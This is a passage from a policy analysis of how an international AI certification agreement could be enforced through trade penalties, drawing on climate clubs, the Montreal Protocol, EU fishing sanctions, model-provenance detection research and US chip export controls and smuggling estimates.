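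Enforcement would then be the default, and governments that wanted to avoid it would have to organise to change the international rules. Trager and colleagues say a similar requirement has worked well in parts of maritime regulation. They concede that founding states would need more political will to accept a requirement than a request, though leaders could honestly present the requirement to voters as a serious attempt to solve the problem.

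The requirement also adds E to the cost of membership. A member saves both C and E by leaving, so it stays only if L + B > C + E. Suppose Arden, a large market that buys 40 per cent of Selvia's affected exports, leaves the agreement. Giving up Arden's AI products would cost Selvia another $0.7 billion.

| Who is certified, besides Selvia | L + B | C + E | Does Selvia stay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 5.5 | 2.0 | Yes |
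| Everyone except Tarvania | 4.5 | 2.5 | Yes |
| Everyone except Tarvania and Arden | 2.5 | 3.2 | No |

After Arden leaves, Selvia still meets each of the original conditions when they are taken separately. Membership is worth $2.5 billion to Selvia, more than the $2 billion cost of complying, and losing the certificate would cost it $2.5 billion, more than the $1.2 billion cost of enforcing. But complying and enforcing together cost $3.2 billion, so Selvia leaves too. Countries that export to Selvia then have less to lose by leaving.

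Trager and colleagues fear a cascade of this kind. They think that if a few key markets left, the agreement might survive only in a weaker form, with optional enforcement, or not at all. Selvia would stay in the weaker agreement and save $1.2 billion a year, as long as enough other members kept enforcing voluntarily.

A large member could also weaken the agreement without leaving it. If Arden kept its certificate but stopped enforcing, the IAIO would have to either ignore the breach or expel the member whose market keeps others in the agreement. The IAIO could therefore credibly threaten to expel Selvia, but not Arden. Retaliation by a large outsider would weaken the agreement further by raising E for every member that enforced.

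### Nordhaus's climate club

Climate policy has a similar problem. Every country gains when others cut greenhouse-gas emissions, so each has reason to let others pay for the cuts. In *Climate Clubs*, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) analysed a club whose members set a minimum price for emitting a ton of carbon dioxide and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members.

Nordhaus's model divides the world into 15 regions and uses output, emissions and trade data from around 2011. He used it to look for stable coalitions, in which no region or group of regions could do better by joining or leaving. He ran it for 44 combinations of four carbon prices, from $12.50 to $100 a ton, and eleven tariffs, from zero to 10 per cent.

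Without a tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. At $12.50 or $25 a ton, every region joined when the tariff was about 2 per cent or more. At $50, a tariff of at least 5 per cent achieved over 90 per cent of the possible gains from cooperation. At $100, some regions stayed out even with a 10 per cent tariff.

With medium tariffs, the $100 target produced a lower average global carbon price than the $50 target did. Most regions preferred the tariff to such expensive cuts, and the few remaining members were too small a market for their tariffs to hurt much. An IAIO with very strict standards could likewise govern less AI than one with modest standards.

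Across the 40 combinations with a tariff, the United States joined in 70 per cent, China in 63 per cent and South Africa in only 45 per cent, so size alone did not keep countries out. South Africa emits a lot of carbon for each dollar of output, which makes compliance expensive. Tarvania similarly stays out because it has high compliance costs and little trade to lose.

In Nordhaus's model, members also profit from punishing outsiders. In one example, the carbon price is $25 and the other rich countries have already joined. The United States would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining if there were no tariff, but would gain $44.1 billion if there were a 4 per cent tariff. Of the $52.3 billion difference, $15.6 billion comes from avoiding other members' tariffs. The other $36.7 billion comes from the tariffs the United States would impose on countries still outside, partly because a large buyer's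 tariff pushes foreign sellers to cut their prices. E is therefore negative in the model, which assumes that outsiders do not retaliate.

Unlike a tariff, a ban on AI imports would raise no revenue, and it would deprive buyers of products they wanted. A ban on chip exports would cost Nvidia and its suppliers sales. Because enforcing these bans would hurt the IAIO's own members, the threat of losing their certificates would be more necessary to make them enforce than a similar threat would be in Nordhaus's climate club.

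The climate tariff is also very broad. Nordhaus rejected the usual proposal, a duty based on the carbon emitted in making each import, partly because much of a country's emissions comes from things it doesn't export. The United States exports less than 1 per cent of its electricity, for example, so a carbon duty would barely affect its coal power stations. *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Lashkaripour, 2025) tested both ideas in a newer model. Carbon border taxes delivered 3.4 per cent of what an ideal worldwide carbon price could achieve, while a Nordhaus-style club could achieve 33 to 68 per cent.

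Like a carbon duty, the IAIO's import ban covers only some goods, namely those whose supply chains include uncertified AI. If companies used AI to make almost everything, the ban would be nearly as broad as Nordhaus's tariff. But if customs officers applied it only to AI products, a country that used its AI mainly at home would lose little.

In Nordhaus's model, climate damage grows steadily with emissions, so a club can achieve most of its purpose even if some countries stay out. A single uncertified country with a dangerous frontier AI model could undermine an AI agreement far more than one non-member could undermine a climate club. Nordhaus did not model damage with a catastrophic threshold, and he warns that such a threshold would raise different problems.

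### Do treaties with penalties work better?

The record of real treaties is mixed. In 2022 the global health lawyer Steven Hoffman and colleagues published a review of research on whether treaties achieve their aims. Hoffman writes in Democracy Without Borders that, in a ten-year project, the team went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. They then pooled the results of the 82 better-quality ones.

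Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall, and some may have done harm. In these fields, enforcement provisions such as financial sanctions or expulsion were the only design choice that seemed to help, while complaint procedures, oversight and transparency did not. If the same is true of AI, the IAIO's audits would achieve little without trade laws to back them up.

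Trager and colleagues cite the review as evidence that agreements succeed most often when their enforcement provisions are linked to trade and finance laws. This conflates two findings, that treaties about trade and finance worked and that enforcement provisions showed promise in treaties about other subjects. Neither finding comes from a direct test of a trade penalty attached to a safety standard.

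The finding on enforcement is also tentative. Governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, which would make the penalties look more effective than they are. The review found larger effects when researchers measured from a treaty's signing than from its ratification or entry into force. A penalty usually applies only once a treaty is in force, so it can explain the early effects only if governments change their behaviour before it applies. Poirier and Hoffman think negotiating and signing a treaty may change behaviour by itself.

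They also found signs that treaties negotiated by fewer countries had larger effects, perhaps because large groups weaken the text to satisfy everyone. This somewhat supports starting an IAIO with a small group, although it would begin with a smaller L.

### The ban on trade in ozone-depleting chemicals

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 combined a trade penalty with money, and it succeeded. It limited and later phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. Companies used CFCs in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronics.

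UNEP's *Article 4* required members to stop importing the main CFCs from non-members in 1990 and to stop exporting to them in 1993. Members could exempt a non-member that they found in full compliance, so the penalty depended on a country's conduct, as it would under certification. According to Duncan Brack, negotiators later disagreed about whether the penalty's main purpose had been to bring countries into the treaty or to stop CFC factories from moving to countries outside it.

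South Korea is perhaps the most important example in the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). Its production of ozone-depleting chemicals was growing, and it could probably have supplied itself. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the treaty required members to consider banning goods made with CFCs, even if none remained in the product. South Korea joined in 1992. A year later the members decided against the ban, because detecting tiny traces of the chemicals would have cost far more than it was worth. The threat may therefore have helped to bring South Korea in without ever being carried out.

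The trade ban did not persuade India and China to join. Together they had nearly 40 per cent of the world's people and could expect large markets at home, and they made clear that they would join only if rich countries paid enough. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund for developing countries' extra costs, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million to cover India and China. Developing countries also got ten more years to phase out the chemicals. Very few of them apart from Mexico had joined before 1990, but by 1997 the treaty had 163 members, and every UN member state has since joined.

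The fund lowered C for India and China. When they joined, L rose for every country still outside, because those countries had fewer partners left to trade with. The OECD describes this effect as an accelerator. It concludes that the fund and the trade ban together created a strong incentive, though it could not separate their effects.

Compliance also cost companies less than they had expected because they quickly found substitutes. World production and consumption of CFCs and halons, a related group of chemicals used in fire extinguishers, had fallen by about 60 per cent by 1993. A country that gives up developing frontier AI has no such substitute, unless it is content to use other countries' certified models.

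### Yellow and red cards for fishing states

The European Union uses access to its fish market to change how other governments police their fishing fleets. It buys enough fish to do this alone. If the European Commission finds that a government is failing to control illegal fishing, it can issue a yellow card, a formal warning with an action plan but no penalty. If the government doesn't reform, the Commission can issue a red card. EU countries must then refuse wild sea fish caught by the red-carded country's vessels (European Commission, *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2024)171*, 2024).

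By 2022 the Commission had given 27 countries yellow cards and had lifted 14 of the cards after one to four years. Six countries had received red cards, and three had since come off the list.

Thailand, a major tuna processor, got a yellow card in 2015, the same year as its aviation warning. It passed new fishing laws, introduced criminal penalties for the worst offences and improved its tracing of catches. The Commission lifted the card in 2019. No ban took effect, so the threat of losing the EU market seems to have been enough.

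Countries that don't sell fish to the EU have much less to fear, and 14 of the 27 countries had little or no such trade. Owners of vessels that fly a red-carded country's flag can also register them elsewhere and keep selling to the EU. Since January 2024 the EU has closed its ports to vessels from listed countries and barred its citizens from owning or managing those vessels, which gives the listed countries more to lose.

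Reforms can also stall or fade. Ghana and Panama relaxed their controls after the Commission lifted their first yellow cards, and each received a second. Ghana received its second in 2021, and *Fisheries sector fears protracted validity of EU yellow card* (Business & Financial Times, 2026) reports that the industry is increasingly unsure how long it will last.

Vietnam has had a yellow card, the European Commission's warning over illegal fishing, since 2017. In October 2026 a deputy prime minister called removing the card a particularly important political task for the rest of the year, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnam targets EC's IUU fishing 'yellow card' removal as top political priority* (2026). Lecourrier.vn's *Lutte contre la pêche INN* (2026) reports that the country was preparing for the Commission's sixth inspection. Vietnam has kept its access to the EU market through nine years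 of warnings, but its government still takes the threat of losing it seriously.

The EU's own members must all check the documents that come with imported fish, but some check far more thoroughly than others. Together they rejected only 29 consignments in 2019. A shared electronic system for these checks became compulsory in January 2026, according to the European Commission. The IAIO would have a similar problem if a member passed the enforcement law that its certificate required but hired too few customs officers to enforce it.

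### Penalties or rewards?

Trager and colleagues want the IAIO, or a separate organisation, to share safe AI technology as well. This reward raises B, and helping countries with the cost of regulation lowers C. Either can make a country join when the threat of lost trade is too weak.

A penalty costs members little once every country has joined, because nobody is left to punish, while they must keep paying for rewards. But a penalty can't help a government that wants to comply but lacks the staff or money. Partly for this reason, FATF eased its listing rules for the poorest countries, and Nordhaus would exempt low-income countries from his club until they grew richer.

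Rewards also invite bargaining. Nordhaus imagines three regions that gain 300 units by cooperating and decide by majority how to divide them. They might agree on 100 each, but two of them could instead take 110 each and leave 80 for the third. The third could then offer one of them a better deal, and so on without end. He therefore leaves payments between countries out of his model.

The Montreal fund limited this problem by paying only for agreed extra costs of compliance. An AI fund could similarly pay for regulators, inspectors and better security at data centres, which would reduce the danger as well as the cost. Sharing advanced technology is riskier because a country could take the benefits and leave, as O'Keefe worries in his Chips for Peace plan.

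In the invented example, another $0.8 billion a year in benefits would keep Selvia in the agreement after Arden left. Tarvania would need more than $30 billion a year in extra benefits to join, even if every other country already had. The real fund that India and China held out for was far smaller.

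## Can importing countries tell which products use uncertified AI?

A product made with the help of AI may contain no trace of it, so the IAIO's import rule could be even harder to apply than the ban on goods made with CFCs that the Montreal Protocol's members abandoned.

### What the import rule covers

Trager and colleagues word the rule in three ways. In their summary, members ban goods whose supply chains "integrate" AI from uncertified countries. In the main text, the ban covers only "relevant AI products", but it applies to domestic sales as well as imports. In a later list of duties, members must require "any AI involved in product development" to have been trained in a certified country. Under this last version, an importer of office chairs would have to know whether the designer had used a chatbot and, if so, where it was trained.

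It can be unclear where a model comes from. A company in an uncertified country can rent chips in a certified one, and the members would have to decide whether a model trained that way counts as certified. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods, and expect that export-control systems will have to adapt.

### A foreign chatbot

Suppose Selvia has lost its certificate and a Selvian company offers a chatbot over the internet. Customs officers never see it, but a regulator can identify the company from its website, app-store account and payment details. The regulator can then order app stores to remove the app and internet providers to block the site. Some users will get around the block, but the company will lose most of its customers, including almost all the businesses.

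Uncertified AI is harder to detect when it is sold through a middleman. A French company could sell a chatbot under its own name and pass every question to the Selvian model. The regulator could demand the company's contracts, bills and network records, which would probably reveal the arrangement. Between inspections, the regulator would have to trust the company, because a chatbot's owner can switch models in minutes.

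### A downloaded model

Many developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can download these "open-weight" models and run them on their own computers. Downloading one from abroad involves no shipment of goods and often no payment. Airbnb uses customised versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. It told congressional investigators that it had paid no Chinese developer and had no contract with one, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

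A regulator with the legal power to inspect a company's servers could still learn a good deal about which models the company runs. An unaltered copy of a published model is easy to recognise because its files match the published ones exactly. If the company has altered the weights, the regulator can compare them statistically with the original's. Training starts from random numbers, so separately trained models arrange their internal units in unrelated ways, while a modified copy keeps much of the original arrangement.

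In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) checked 21 open-weight models, which form 210 pairs, for shared origins. Their tests identified all 69 related pairs, even when developers had trained a copied model much further. A developer could still hide a copy from these tests by shuffling the model's internal units, which doesn't change its answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed another test that first matches up the units. It worked even when they retrained whole layers of a copied model from scratch, but it doesn't give an exact probability of error.

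These methods may work less well on other kinds of model. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that such methods, developed for text models, were much worse at identifying models that also handle other media, such as images.

### A fine-tuned or distilled model

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on much less data. The American company Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor programming tool, on a base model from China's Moonshot AI. According to IANS, this became public only after an independent developer identified the base model.

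Regulators could look for such cases by sending a product prompts and examining its answers. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) gave pairs of models thousands of random prompts and counted how often both produced the same next word or piece of a word. If a model agreed with its suspected parent significantly more often than with unrelated models, they concluded that it was derived from that parent. They tested over 600 models and caught 80 to 90 per cent of the derived ones, and 90 to 95 per cent of the models they flagged were derived from the parent they named.

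A regulator should expect more false alarms than this, because most of the models in the experiment were derived from another model, and those in most imported products might not be. Suppose 1 per cent of 10,000 products contain an uncertified model, and a test catches 85 per cent of them but flags 2 per cent of the rest. It would flag 85 products correctly and 198 wrongly. A flag could therefore justify an inspection but not a ban. The test produced far fewer false positives when Nikolić and colleagues already suspected a particular parent model, so it would be more useful for following up a tip.

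The models in the experiment were also small, with at most 4 billion weights, and nobody had tried to disguise them. Nikolić and colleagues say that a company could alter its model's answers to weaken the test. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that methods using only a model's answers are less reliable than those using its weights.

Distillation leaves weaker evidence. A developer asks one model, the teacher, many questions and trains another model, the student, on the answers. The student contains none of the teacher's weights, so Zhu and colleagues' tests treat the two as independent. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) found in *Who Taught You That?* that students reproduce some of their teacher's grammatical patterns, but that shared wording alone does not reliably identify the teacher.

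*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) got better results by comparing a student with an earlier version of the same model. If training has made the student much more likely to give a particular teacher's answers, that teacher probably supplied the training data. When the researchers knew the teacher was one of ten candidates, they identified it correctly for all seven real models in their main test.

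A regulator would usually need to know whether any uncertified teacher was involved, which is harder. Rawat and colleagues set a threshold for how strong the evidence had to be. Guessing would be right half the time, and the threshold's accuracy depended heavily on the models they used to set it.

| Models used to set the threshold | Models tested | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own students | The same students | 85.5 |
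| The researchers' own students | Seven real distilled models | 53.6 |
| Six real models with the same teacher | The seventh, in turn | 92.9 |
| Students of two teachers | Students of a third teacher | 60.5 |

The method also needs the probabilities that a model assigns to words, which many companies don't reveal. When Rawat and colleagues could see only the teacher's final answers, not its reasoning, the method failed completely at identifying the teacher. Each student they studied had a single teacher, but a commercial developer may use several.

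Even a perfect test might catch too many products. A Reuters review of more than 300 documents found Chinese organisations using American models' output to train rivals, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reports that, according to China's commerce ministry, many American companies have distilled Chinese models, meaning they trained their own models on the Chinese models' output. If China were uncertified and distilling its models counted as using uncertified AI, the ban could cover many American models too.

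### A car part designed with AI

Suppose an engineer in Germany uses a Selvian model to design a brake bracket. A customs officer can weigh the bracket, X-ray it and test the metal, but none of this will show which model the engineer used, because the bracket contains no model to query or compare. The officer could ask for a declaration, and a regulator could search the design office's computers for software, bills and saved conversations. But if the engineer used the model on a private laptop, even the manufacturer might not know.

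A car has thousands of parts from hundreds of suppliers, and people at each supplier may use several AI models a day. A carmaker could ask every supplier to promise that it used only certified AI, but the carmaker would have little way of checking.

### Can paperwork fill the gap?

Trager and colleagues suggest chain-of-custody records, which follow a product through each company that handles it. The Forest Stewardship Council uses them for timber because certified and uncertified planks look alike. An auditor can catch a sawmill cheating by checking whether it sold more certified wood than it bought. This check doesn't work for AI, because a company can copy a model without limit and use it without depleting it.

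Software companies already keep inventories of the components in their programs, and an AI bill of materials extends the idea to models and training data. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, generated inventories for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, a popular model-sharing site. Every inventory had the required basic structure, but details such as a model's limitations and safety risks were often missing.

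A complete inventory could still be false. *ES-Trace* (2026) points out that the programs that generate inventories commonly take their information from model cards, which are descriptions that publishers write. If a company hides its model's origin on the card, the inventory won't show it either.

Erfan and colleagues describe newer systems that create signed records during training, some backed by secure hardware. These records could let an honest developer prove which data and base model went into a training run. They would do little to expose a developer who kept a second run secret, and they can't cover models already in circulation.

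### Two American bans

The United States already excludes some products because of their software's origin. Under a Commerce Department rule issued in January 2025, carmakers can't sell new cars, starting with the 2027 model year, if their software for automated driving or external communications comes from companies linked to China or Russia. The rule leaves out most other software. Restrictions on hardware follow in 2030.

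Carmakers must declare each year that they comply and keep the supporting records for ten years. The Commerce Department had proposed making them submit inventories of their components, but dropped the requirement from the final rule. It also exempted most open-source software unless a company had modified it for its own products without sharing the changes. The rule is practical because it applies to a few functions and to large companies that know their main suppliers. It does not cover the software engineers use to design parts such as the brakes.

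The American ban on goods made with forced labour is closer to the broad IAIO rule because it also depends on how a product was made. Since June 2022, customs officers have presumed that anything produced wholly or partly in China's Xinjiang region, or by a listed company, was made with forced labour. The importer must provide "clear and convincing evidence" to the contrary. In the first three years, officers stopped more than 10,000 shipments, worth over $3 billion.

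This approach spares the government from having to prove what happened in a distant factory. But officers have physical clues to work with, such as chemical traces in cotton that can point to where it grew, and importers can follow a material from one supplier to the next. If a law presumed that every imported good involved uncertified AI, honest importers would have no good way to prove otherwise. A presumption could work for AI products themselves, where the seller has a model to show the inspector. (Whether trade law allows bans based on how a product was made is a separate question.)

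### What would a ban cost the countries that impose it?

A ban becomes more expensive once companies have built uncertified models into their products. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) investigated the use of Chinese open-weight models in the United States, where companies have adopted them because they are cheap, adaptable and not far behind the best American models. Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads from the leading site for open models over the previous year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). In a comparison the committees cited, the best American open-weight model ranked tenth, behind six Chinese models.

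At Airbnb, Qwen models help with about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day and summarise another 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash, a food-delivery company, had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It said replacing one of these models, embedded in a larger system, could take up to six months.

The committees' Republican chairmen compare this with the network equipment that American carriers bought from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later paid $5 billion to replace, and say AI models are harder to trace. But DoorDash also said it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately, so the comparison probably exaggerates replacement costs for many companies. Three companies are too few to estimate the cost for the whole economy.

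Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. They don't propose a general ban, but they do recommend an AI bill of materials and a standard for recording where models come from.

A ban on downloaded models would also put little pressure on the country that made them. Airbnb and DoorDash pay Chinese developers nothing, so China would lose no sales if they stopped using its models, while the two companies would have to pay for replacements. In the terms used earlier, E would be high and L close to zero. This may change. The committees report that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

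### Which version of the rule would work?

The IAIO's members could enforce a ban on online services from uncertified countries and on uncertified models that companies sell or build into AI products. They would need a public list of these models, and a fine-tuned version of a listed model would count as uncertified too. Large sellers would declare which models they used, keep records and let inspectors examine the weights. Penalties for false declarations would have to be high, because inspectors would check only a few products. Companies that already used a listed model could get perhaps a year to replace it.

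The ban should leave out ordinary goods merely designed with AI. It should also leave out distilled models, at least until tests for distillation improve. This second exemption creates a loophole, since a developer could train a student model on an uncertified model's answers and sell it as new. The student model would still need a licence if its own training exceeded the compute threshold.

A narrower ban also gives countries less reason to join. If the enforceable ban covered only a tenth of Selvia's AI-related exports, Selvia would lose $0.5 billion a year instead of $5 billion, even if every other country applied it. Including the benefits of membership, joining would be worth $1 billion a year, which is half the cost of complying. Selvia would stay out unless it also needed the members' chips and cloud computing.

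## How well do chip and cloud restrictions hold, and for how long?

No government has yet withheld chips or cloud computing because of another country's AI safety rules. The closest test is the American attempt, since October 2022, to keep advanced AI chips from China. China has a chip industry, a huge market and plenty of money, so it should be harder to cut off than almost any other country. Controls that China partly evades might still work against Selvia.

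### The American controls since 2022

The US Commerce Department issued the first broad controls on 7 October 2022, requiring companies to get a licence to sell China advanced AI chips or the equipment for making them. A year later, the department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), tightened the limits in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

Nvidia designed weaker chips for China that stayed within US export limits. About a million Nvidia chips, mostly these models, reached China legally in 2024, according to *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI chips and models. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for one popular model, the H20. It relented in July, but China then restricted H20 imports.

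In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than those allowed before. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) carried this out in January and replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. The Institute for Progress (2026), an American think tank, estimated that the change could let up to a million chips into China, with about four times the combined computing power of the AI chips China could make that year.

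BIS received requests to sell China 3.4 million AI chips and approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Far fewer reached the mainland. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. By November, several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while some 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

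The US changed which chips China could legally buy at least five times in four years. For much of 2026, the Chinese government was doing more than the US government to keep Nvidia's H200 chips out of China, so the small number of deliveries is poor evidence that the US controls were working.

### The rules in December 2026

| Transaction | American rule |
|---|---|
| Selling China chips up to about the level of the H200 | Licence, decided case by case |
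| Selling China more powerful AI chips | Licence, normally refused |
| Selling advanced AI chips to a Chinese-owned company in another country | Licence |
| Supplying chips to a foreign data centre that rents large amounts of computing to Chinese companies | Licence, decided case by case |
| Selling advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence, unless the buyer's parent company is American and the seller reports the sale |

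The rule on Chinese-owned companies is old, and guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) restated it in May. The rules on data centres and on the five countries took effect on 19 November through the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule.

Until November, a Chinese company that couldn't import a chip could generally rent the same chip in Malaysia. Now a licence is needed once a data centre provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the limit is about 760 H100s. On the assumptions used earlier, that many chips would take 38 days to perform 10^24 FLOP and more than ten years to perform 10^26.

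Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres that operate as a unit share one limit. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or social media posts are exempt. It is too early to know what the rule will achieve, but its effect will depend largely on how many licences BIS grants.

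The rule applies to chips exported, re-exported or transferred abroad, so it apparently excludes data centres inside the United States. The Carnegie Endowment wrote in May, before the rule, that Chinese companies were probably renting there too. It thought they preferred other countries because Washington can gather intelligence more easily at home.

BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It may restrict imports from them, require more licences or downgrade their status in the export-control system. As in the IAIO's plan, a whole country can lose trade because its government supervises companies badly. But American officials make the judgement, and they are looking for leaks to China rather than unsafe AI.

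Governments in Southeast Asia responded within days, though so far mostly with promises. Singapore, which had signed the San Francisco Declaration four days before the rule took effect, said it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to get round other countries' laws. Thailand's vice-minister for commerce promised closer scrutiny of data centres, and Indonesia began reviewing the rule (Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Malaysia had already started checking whether companies had re-exported chips.

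### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents of computing power into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power, but roughly a third of China's.

Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two estimates. One starts with indictments and press investigations, which allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. Epoch reduced this number to account for claims that might be false and chips that might never have reached China, then scaled it up for undiscovered cases, assuming that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light. This gave a central estimate of 530,000.

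The other method starts with sales inside China, where journalists have found dozens of dealers selling banned chips. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of dealers by the likely sales of each, then added an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers, which gave an estimate of 700,000.

The two methods roughly agree, but both depend on guesses. About nine-tenths of the alleged total comes from two cases, an American indictment of people linked to the server maker Supermicro and the case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 of those chips, but Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The detection rate is even less certain, because the researchers had to borrow it from fields such as tax evasion and corporate fraud.

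Other estimates are lower but overlap. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Its evidence included 132 listings for controlled chips found on three Chinese online marketplaces (CNAS, 2025). An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended this work to 2025 and estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took part of its dealer model from CNAS.

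Customs records are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the gap would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but a gap this large on one route makes the lowest estimates hard to believe.

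Legal sales could matter more than smuggling. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved 879,000 chips for sale to China. If most were H200s, which calculate about as fast as H100s, BIS approved more computing power than smugglers had probably delivered by the end of 2025.

Even one-tenth of the estimated smuggled chips, working together, could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 44 days. But the chips have many owners, and small batches in different buildings are much less useful for a large training run.

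### How much computing do Chinese companies rent abroad?

Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much American computing power China rents from them. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The estimate starts with the 16 million that large American cloud companies own, out of about 20 million sold worldwide since 2022, and subtracts what American AI developers rent. The upper figure would be almost half the world's supply, so it is best read as a ceiling.

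A rough cross-check points to the lower end. ChinaTalk added up shipments, smuggling, Chinese production and foreign cloud access, and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. Its other estimate, based on how much computing China's AI industry needs, was 2.8 million, though its article *How Much Compute Does China Have?* warns that both could be wrong. Epoch AI's figures imply that about 1.9 million H100-equivalents were physically in China at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. Subtracting that from ChinaTalk's 2.7 million suggests that Chinese companies were renting about 800,000 abroad, slightly more than smugglers had delivered.

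Rented chips also seem to be more important for the best models. The Carnegie Endowment found that companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance apparently relied mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their best models. A rented data centre can offer thousands of the newest chips in one place, with engineers to maintain them.

For four years, the controls left rented computing open, a channel about as large as smuggling. Access to rented computing is also easier to cut off than a smuggled chip is to recover. If BIS refuses most licences in 2027, the next generation of Chinese models should be a clearer test of whether withholding computing works.

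### What could inspectors verify within a year?

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) identified ten checks that the US government, exporters or private auditors could introduce in about a year, and rated how effective each would be.

| Question | Check | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the chips? | Timing a chip's replies to trusted servers | High |
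| | Inspecting the data centre | High |
| | Asking at short notice for a random chip back | High |
| | Inspecting by fixed video camera | Medium |
| | Directing a live video tour | Medium |
| | Tracing shipping documents | Low |
| Who is buying them? | Researching the buyer's owners and links | Medium |
| | Auditing the exporter's research on buyers | Medium |
| What are they for? | Auditing how much computing a cloud company gives each customer | Medium |
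| | Comparing the declared use with the customer's business | Low |

Timing checks use the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A server sends a question that only one particular chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Kuala Lumpur is about 2,500 kilometres from Shenzhen, so a server in Malaysia could easily confirm that a chip had not gone to China. The check is cheap and reveals nothing about the customer's work. Inspectors learn little from it about chips in transit or in a warehouse, because those chips are switched off.

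Asking a company to return randomly chosen chips is a cruder check, but it works on the same stock. A company missing a third of its chips couldn't return most random samples in full. In the Megaspeed case, about 37 per cent of the chips were allegedly missing. If so, a random sample of ten would have had a 99 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip.

Physical inspections can also settle the matter, but they are expensive, and prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that the defendants deceived inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for risky exports and for cases where a cheaper check finds something odd. They doubt that BIS can do much of this alone, given its small budget and outdated technology, and suggest that it accredit private auditors, though no system for doing so exists yet.

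Location checks do nothing about remote access, but an audit of a cloud company's records can show, for example, that one customer had 5,000 chips for three months. That is enough to enforce a limit like the one BIS introduced in November. The audit wouldn't show what the customer trained, and it wouldn't always show who was behind the customer, so auditors would also have to research the customer's ownership.

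These checks also start from a list of declared chips, so they miss chips that have already disappeared. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that enforcement will fail first at finding hidden chips. They note that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner but had located the buildings for only 15 per cent, having looked only for large sites.

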